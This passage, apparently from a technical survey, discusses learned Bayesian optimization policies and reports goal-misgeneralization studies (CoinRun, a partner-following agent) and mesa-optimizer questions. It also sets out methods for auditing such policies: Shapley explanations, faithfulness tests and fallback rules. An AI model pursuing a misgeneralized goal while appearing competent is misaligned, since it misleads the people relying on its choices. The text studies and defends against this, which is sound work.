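MetaBO has no such division. The connection between the bump and the peak exists only in the network, which combines everything into one score. A high score at 0.75 could reflect a prediction of a good result there or a preference for that location. The two always coincided in training, so the network may never have learned to represent them separately.

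### Goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers study the wrong-goal explanation as *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a failure in which a system still acts capably in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

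Langosco and colleagues note that capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward. The two are separate in CoinRun, where a program can jump over obstacles well while heading for the wrong place. They are barely separate in Bayesian optimization. The policy can run any recipe at any time, so reaching 0.75 takes no skill. The hard part is learning which recipes give good results, and because the reward comes from those results, a policy that is wrong about the function is also wrong about the reward.

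Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They test this by checking whether a little extra training teaches it the task much faster than training from scratch would. Their definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, so a policy could show goal misgeneralization on Rhino-2 without being a mesa-optimizer. It is also possible for a mesa-optimizer to have exactly the intended objective.

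One of their examples closely resembles the shifted peak. A program had to visit colored spheres in an unknown order, and during training a partner always demonstrated the correct order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The program kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it received the penalties as input.

### Telling a wrong belief from a wrong goal

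The experiments after the miss would be more informative than the miss itself.

| What the policy does after running 0.75 | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Searches outward from 0.75 and follows any improvement | A wrong belief that it corrects |
| Keeps returning to 0.75 despite poor results | A wrong goal, or an inability to use the new result |
| Scatters its experiments without a pattern | A loss of capability |

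An outward search could succeed quickly. A policy that tried 0.73, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.79 in turn would measure 0.21 at 0.79, in its sixth experiment overall, and that result would show that it was close to the peak.

Repeatedly choosing 0.75 would be harder to interpret, because the program that followed the wrong partner received its penalties directly, whereas a poor result reaches MetaBO's network only through the surrogate's changed predictions. Researchers could make the evidence easier to use by adding a result of 0.21 at 0.79 to the record before the second experiment. A policy that favors good results should then search near 0.79. If it still chose 0.75, they could train it briefly on a few shifted functions. Quick learning would rule out a general lack of capability, but wouldn't by itself show whether a belief or a goal had caused the error.

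NAP allows a more direct test because it also predicts results. If it predicted a high result at 0.75 before evaluating that point, the wrong prediction would explain the choice. If it predicted about −1.0 there after the miss and still gave 0.75 the highest score, the prediction couldn't explain the choice.

Even then, the predictions might not drive the scores. Langosco and colleagues found such a mismatch in CoinRun between the part of the system that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the program went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This test also ruled out reaching the wall as the program's goal.

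Researchers could also look for internal values that represent the expected location of the peak and change them from 0.75 to 0.80. If the policy then ran 0.80, those values would influence its choice. But the edit would have the same effect if the values stored a target location rather than a belief about where the peak is. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to check whether a poor result at 0.75 changes the stored location, as it should if the location is a belief.

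The published results on MetaBO aren't detailed enough to tell whether its policy is a mesa-optimizer. Volpp and colleagues evaluated it on standard functions with larger shifts and different scales than in training. They report how many experiments it took to reach a low regret and mark the cases where it failed to do so within 30, but they don't report which points it chose. In the failed cases, those points would show whether the policy kept making choices that would have been good in training.

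The right repair depends on whether a policy fails through incompetence or because it has a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving a system's model of the world would probably make it more competent in new situations, but could worsen the effects of a wrong goal, because the system would pursue it more effectively. A better surrogate might fix a policy that is mistaken about where the peak is, but it wouldn't fix one that favors a location regardless of the result.

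More varied training can help in either case. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with game length. In a game where a program collects apples and needs shields only while monsters are around, programs trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games fixed this. A selection policy trained only on short budgets could have the same weakness.

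Rare cases may still have too little influence on training. Suppose one Rhino-2 function in 1,000 has a shifted peak, and a policy never recovers from missing it. When $h$ is 0.75, the policy's best result on that function stays at −0.25 instead of reaching 1.0, a loss of 1.25. Averaged over all the functions, that loss is only 0.00125, so correcting it would barely raise the average reward that training maximizes.

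*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimizes a policy's largest shortfall on any task, relative to the best policy for that task. Under this objective, the shifted function counts for the full 1.25. The paper proves that a wrong goal can survive training that approximately maximizes average reward, but not training that approximately minimizes the worst shortfall. In tests on small grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust than training on randomly drawn tasks, which is how MetaBO learns. However, they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall.

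## Explaining and checking a recommended experiment

To decide whether to run a recipe that the optimizer proposes, a chemist needs to know why it was chosen, what result to expect, and when to overrule the proposal. The surrogate model provides the expected result, along with its uncertainty. Explaining the choice and knowing when to overrule it are harder, even when the selection rule is a short formula.

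### Dividing a score among the settings

ShapleyBO divides a recipe's upper confidence bound (UCB) among its settings (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration For Exosuit Personalization*, 2025). It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the settings, and the payoff is the amount by which the recipe's UCB exceeds the average UCB over the search space.

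Suppose the recipe for film B, the uncertain candidate from the first section, has only two settings, temperature and annealing time. The software fixes some settings at B's values and averages the surrogate's predictions over all possible values of the others.

| Settings fixed at B's values | Mean | Uncertainty | UCB, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.22 |
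| Annealing time | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

A setting's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the software fixes that setting, across all possible orders of fixing the settings. Fixing temperature first adds 0.22 and fixing it second adds 0.36, so its Shapley value is 0.29. Annealing time accounts for the remaining 0.31.

Because UCB is a sum, each share also splits into two parts. For setting $j$,

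$$\phi_j(\mathrm{UCB}) = \phi_j(\mu) + \kappa\,\phi_j(\sigma)$$

where $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value and $\kappa$ is the weight on uncertainty.

| Setting | From expected value | From uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.05 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Annealing time | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The totals are almost equal, but for different reasons. The surrogate predicts that this annealing time will give a better film, whereas the temperature scores well only because the laboratory has little data near it. A chemist who knows that the material decomposes at that temperature has good reason to overrule the proposal, since the experiment would mostly show what the chemist already knows.

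Rodemann and colleagues checked the method on a function with four settings, each more influential than the last, and the shares grew in the expected order. When uncertainty was weighted heavily, the shares also showed the search moving from exploring to refining. Calculating exact shares takes a lot of computing when there are many settings (20 settings have more than a million combinations), so ShapleyBO estimates them by sampling. *HyperSHAP*, a 2026 conference paper from a team that includes researchers at the German center L3S, applies Shapley values to hyperparameter tuning and also covers interactions between settings.

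### Knowing more than the optimizer

Rodemann and colleagues used simulated humans to test whether these shares help people decide when to overrule the optimizer. The task was to adjust two settings of a back exosuit, a wearable device that assists with lifting, using preference data from 15 people. Each simulated human was a second Bayesian optimizer that started with 90 data points, while the main one started with 3. The simulated human replaced a proposal when the ratio between the two settings' shares of the expected value differed from its own usual ratio by more than a factor of two.

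Over 40 repetitions of ten steps each, this team had the best average result for all 15 people, and its lead was statistically significant for 10. The team beat the optimizer alone, the simulated human alone, and another team that compared the proposed settings themselves instead of their Shapley values.

The advantage depended on the simulated human's knowledge. The supplement to an earlier version, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), reports that every team did worse than the optimizer alone when the researchers drastically cut the 90 data points. A surprising proposal is therefore a poor reason to intervene unless the chemist has information that the surrogate lacks. CISPA, the German research center where Rodemann works, says the next step is user studies with real people.

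CoExBO, from Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, involved real experts. It starts by asking the expert to compare pairs of recipes, and fits a model of which recipes the expert believes in. Each round then has four steps:

1. The software finds the recipe with the highest ordinary UCB.
2. It finds a second recipe by maximizing a version of UCB that also takes in the expert's beliefs.
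3. It shows both, with pictures of the surrogate and Shapley values for each setting, and the expert picks one.
4. After the experiment, it estimates the probability that the expert picked the better recipe.

The expert's beliefs count for less as data accumulate. In the combined prediction, their share of the weight at round $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma t^2}$$

With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.01$, the limit is a half at round 10 and a tenth at round 30. The second recipe therefore approaches the first, and Adachi and colleagues prove that even a badly mistaken expert can't worsen the long-run rate of progress. The guarantee offers little protection in the first few experiments, where a laboratory with a small budget could still waste most of its runs following a wrong belief.

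Four battery researchers used CoExBO to look for electrolytes that conduct ions well. They worked on two problems, one with a well-known mixture and one with a mixture new to all of them. On both, the researchers and the software together found good mixtures faster than eight other methods, and the explanations made the researchers' choices more accurate and sped up the search further. One participant relied heavily on the software's suggestions at first, while another always trusted their own preferences, even after the surrogate had improved. A trial with four people is too small to show how common either habit is.

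In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), experts also choose among candidates, which the software selects for both high scores and variety. The paper includes case studies with experts in bioprocessing and reactor design.

### Rules for the whole search space

Some engineers see only the optimizer's final recommendation and then adjust the machine by hand, so they need to know which settings they can safely change. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2024) introduces TNTRules ("tune, no-tune") for them. The method samples recipes evenly across the search space, records the surrogate's prediction for each, and groups neighboring recipes with similar predictions. Each group becomes a rule, such as "if the temperature is between 700 and 740 °C and annealing takes 20 to 30 minutes, quality will be between 1.1 and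 1.4". TNTRules then ranks the rules and shows only the most useful.

To check whether the rules match the surrogate, the researchers drew new recipes from each rule's region and counted how often the surrogate's prediction fell within the rule's stated range. On six tuning tasks, between 81 and 100 percent of predictions did. Ordinary decision rules scored slightly higher on one task, with 84 percent against 81, but there were 977 of them, compared with 5 from TNTRules. A vague rule can score well on this measure because a wide range contains almost any prediction. Even a perfect score shows only that the rules match the surrogate, which may be wrong about the film.

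The largest user study tested these rules on a task anyone can understand, adjusting a simulated egg cooker. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) gave 213 people slightly wrong starting settings and five attempts at each egg. Each person cooked three eggs with only the recommended settings, then three more when also given an explanation as a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence.

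People succeeded with 29 percent of the eggs without explanations and 54 percent with them. All three formats worked about equally well. People also reported understanding the recommendations better, and their average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2.

These results are weaker evidence that explanations help than they appear. Participants always did the eggs without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit this. The explanations also contained part of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the recommended starting temperature was 32 °C and the right one was 34 °C, and the explanation gave 32 to 34 °C as the range to try. That range would help even someone who didn't understand the reason for it. A group given the ranges without being told where they came from would have been a useful comparison.

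### Proposing fewer changes

A recipe is also easier to check if it differs from the usual one in fewer settings. Standard Bayesian optimization often changes settings that hardly matter, sometimes pushing them to the edge of the permitted range. BONSAI (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) returns such settings to their defaults.

BONSAI first finds the highest-scoring recipe, then returns its settings to their normal values one at a time, each time choosing the reset that lowers the score least. It stops when any further reset would bring the total loss above a fixed share of the recipe's original advantage over the best recipe already tried. Suppose the proposed recipe scores 1.60, the best past recipe scores 1.10, and the laboratory allows a loss of 10 percent of that 0.50 advantage. The score can then fall by 0.05, to 1.55. Returning the gas flow to normal lowers the score to 1.58,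 so BONSAI makes that change. Resetting the temperature as well would lower it to 1.30, so BONSAI keeps the proposed temperature.

The chemist then has fewer changes to examine and knows that each remaining one matters to the score. Across many real applications, BONSAI changed substantially fewer settings and still got competitive results, though choosing an experiment took about 1.5 times as long as usual.

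### What carries over to a learned score

BONSAI needs only the values of a score, so a laboratory could apply it to MetaBO's network. However, Daulton and colleagues tested it on expected improvement (EI) and UCB, and a 10 percent loss in the network's score is harder to interpret because that score has no units.

ShapleyBO can also divide MetaBO's score among the settings, but it can't separate the contributions of expected value and uncertainty. It can do this for UCB because UCB adds the two. MetaBO's network combines all its inputs into a score that has no separate terms for them.

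The shares for each setting are also less meaningful in MetaBO than in UCB, where temperature's share of 0.34 is in units of film quality. MetaBO runs whichever recipe scores highest, so any change to the scores that preserves their order would leave its choices the same but could change the shares. Similarly, EI and its logarithm rank recipes identically but can give different shares.

An auditor could instead treat the network's five inputs as the players and calculate how much of the score comes from the surrogate's mean. On the Rhino-2 functions, the answer would be misleading. The network can use the mean to work out where the peak is, so a chart could show a large contribution from the mean. It would look as if the surrogate had predicted a good result at the chosen point, when it had not.

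### Faithful explanations and persuasive ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually determined the choice. An unfaithful explanation can still be persuasive, and the people it convinces may not be able to tell. Readers can test an explanation by using it to predict the choice in a different situation and then checking the prediction.

The explanation for film B is that uncertainty about the temperature raised its score. If that is right, lowering the weight on uncertainty should eventually give film A the higher score, and it does once the weight falls below about 0.71. A network can be tested the same way by changing its inputs instead of the weight. This test is most important for language models that justify their choices in words, as LMABO's does.

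CoExBO's charts are slightly unfaithful by design because, to save computing, they explain an upper limit on the averaged score rather than the score itself. If the uncertainty is 0.1 for half the possible recipes and 0.7 for the rest, the average is 0.4, but CoExBO's shortcut gives 0.5. Adachi and colleagues describe a case in which the ordinary UCB recipe had the higher score, but the chart for the other recipe matched the chemists' view that the lithium salt matters most. Agreement with an expert makes a chart more convincing and may be a sign that the model has learned some chemistry, but it doesn't mean the chart explains the score more accurately.

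The egg study can't show whether people notice bad explanations, because all of its explanations were truthful. Adding a group that receives misleading explanations would test whether the increase in trust depends on the explanation being right.

### Comparing each choice with a written rule

A laboratory can check a learned policy's choice without explaining it. The simplest check is to calculate the expected improvement (EI) of the proposed recipe and divide it by the highest EI available on the same surrogate. A ratio near 1 means that the recipe is almost as good, by this well-understood criterion, as the best one available.

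MetaBO's first choices on Rhino-2 would pass this check. Before any data are collected, EI is the same everywhere, so the ratio at 0.2 is 1. After a result of −0.25, with the same surrogate as before and a search range of 0 to 1, EI is about 0.50 at 0.75 and at most 0.53 anywhere, which gives a ratio of 0.94. EI at these points is equal or close to its maximum, so the policy can use what it learned in training to make these choices.

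For the same reason, the check would not catch the first miss if the peak had moved, but it would catch a policy that then returned to 0.75. The measured result there is about −1.0, so with no measurement noise, the EI of measuring there again is exactly zero.

Comparing with UCB has some theory behind it. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference between the highest UCB available and the UCB of the recipe $x$ that the policy proposes. If every true value lies within $\kappa\sigma$ of the surrogate's mean, the optimum can't exceed the highest UCB, and $f(x)$ can't be below $\mu(x) - \kappa\sigma(x)$. Therefore

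$$f(x^*) - f(x) \le 2\kappa\,\sigma(x) + \Delta(x)$$

The first term shrinks as the laboratory collects data near the recipes it tries. The second term may not shrink unless the laboratory limits it. Daulton and colleagues prove that if the limits tighten suitably over a run, the average regret still falls towards zero, and their bound doesn't depend on how the software found each recipe. A learned policy restricted in this way would have the same guarantee, as long as the surrogate's assumptions hold. NAP has no surrogate, so the laboratory would have to fit one for this purpose.

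However, the limit can block useful planning. A strict check would always reject the test film that reveals which additive works, because that film has an EI of zero.

That is a reason to log disagreements as well as block them. One result can't settle whether a disagreement was justified, since an informative experiment can still produce a bad film. On simulated functions, however, researchers can restore the same history, run EI's choice instead, let the policy continue, and compare the final regret. If the policy's unusual choices usually lead to lower regret, they reflect knowledge or planning. Otherwise, they are errors hidden by good average performance.

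There is a little evidence that tracking accuracy also helps people. Adachi and colleagues credit explanations and feedback on accuracy with making people less likely to accept whatever the software suggests, though their own example has only one participant.

### Restricting what the network can use

FSAF's network doesn't receive a recipe's location, such as its temperature, so it can't favor low temperatures for their own sake. At any given moment, two recipes with the same prediction get the same score. Leaving out the location rules out a hidden preference for it more firmly than any explanation could. However, it also prevents the network from learning where good recipes usually lie, which is what led MetaBO to start at 0.2.

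A laboratory that wants to keep the location as an input can measure its influence by plotting MetaBO's score against temperature while holding the mean, uncertainty, step and budget fixed. If the line is flat, temperature has no direct effect at those values. If the score rises as the temperature falls, MetaBO favours cooler furnaces there, a bias that a test based only on film quality could miss. The chemist would still have to judge whether this preference reflects something true about the materials or an accident of training. When the experiment has many settings, a few plots can also miss a preference for particular combinations.

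### Falling back on unfamiliar tasks

Volpp and colleagues found that MetaBO performs about as well as general-purpose rules when its training tasks have little in common. But a network trained on one family of tasks may not act like EI on another, as MetaBO's failures on short, light pendulums suggest.

The laboratory therefore needs its own test for when to switch to a written rule such as EI. If the training range is known, it can switch before the first experiment, for example when a pendulum is lighter than any in the simulations. It can also compare results with the surrogate's predictions. If 3 or more of the first 10 results fall outside the 95 percent range, the surrogate is probably miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated one would miss that often only about 1 percent of the time. In that case, switching to EI won't help unless the laboratory also repairs the surrogate, because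 EI uses it too.

Comparing the run with training can catch failures that don't show up in the surrogate. On the shifted Rhino-2 function, the result of −1.0 at 0.75 is well within the surrogate's expected range. But in training, a policy that had learned the trick would always reach 1.0 by its second experiment, so failing to do so is a clear sign of an unfamiliar task. Since MetaBO needed fewer than ten experiments on the real pendulum, a laboratory could use it for ten, then switch to EI and keep all the data, losing ten experiments at most.

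CoExBO's gradual return to UCB is the best-supported version of this idea. In simulations with deliberately wrong human choices, its results stayed within the margin of error of ordinary UCB. Those tests covered only human errors, and a network's errors might be more systematic.

### Fitting a formula to the network

Researchers can also look for a short formula that reproduces the network's choices. They record its choices in thousands of situations, fit the formula to some of them and test it on the rest. Geminiani and Klein did a simple version of this when they fitted $\mu + w\sigma$ to IQS-BO's choices. The fit revealed a general pattern, but a single weight $w$ can't reproduce everything a network does.

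If a formula matches the network closely and achieves the same regret, the laboratory can replace the network with the formula. The explanation is then exact, because the formula selects the experiment. Fitting such a formula would produce readable code, as FunBO's search does, but the target would be the network's choices.

High agreement between a formula and the network can be misleading, however. Suppose the network and EI make the same choice in 90 of 100 situations. EI is then a formula with 90 percent agreement, but it explains none of the ten choices where the network differs, and those choices are the reason to train the network. A formula should be tested on those ten, which are also the choices a chemist would most want explained.
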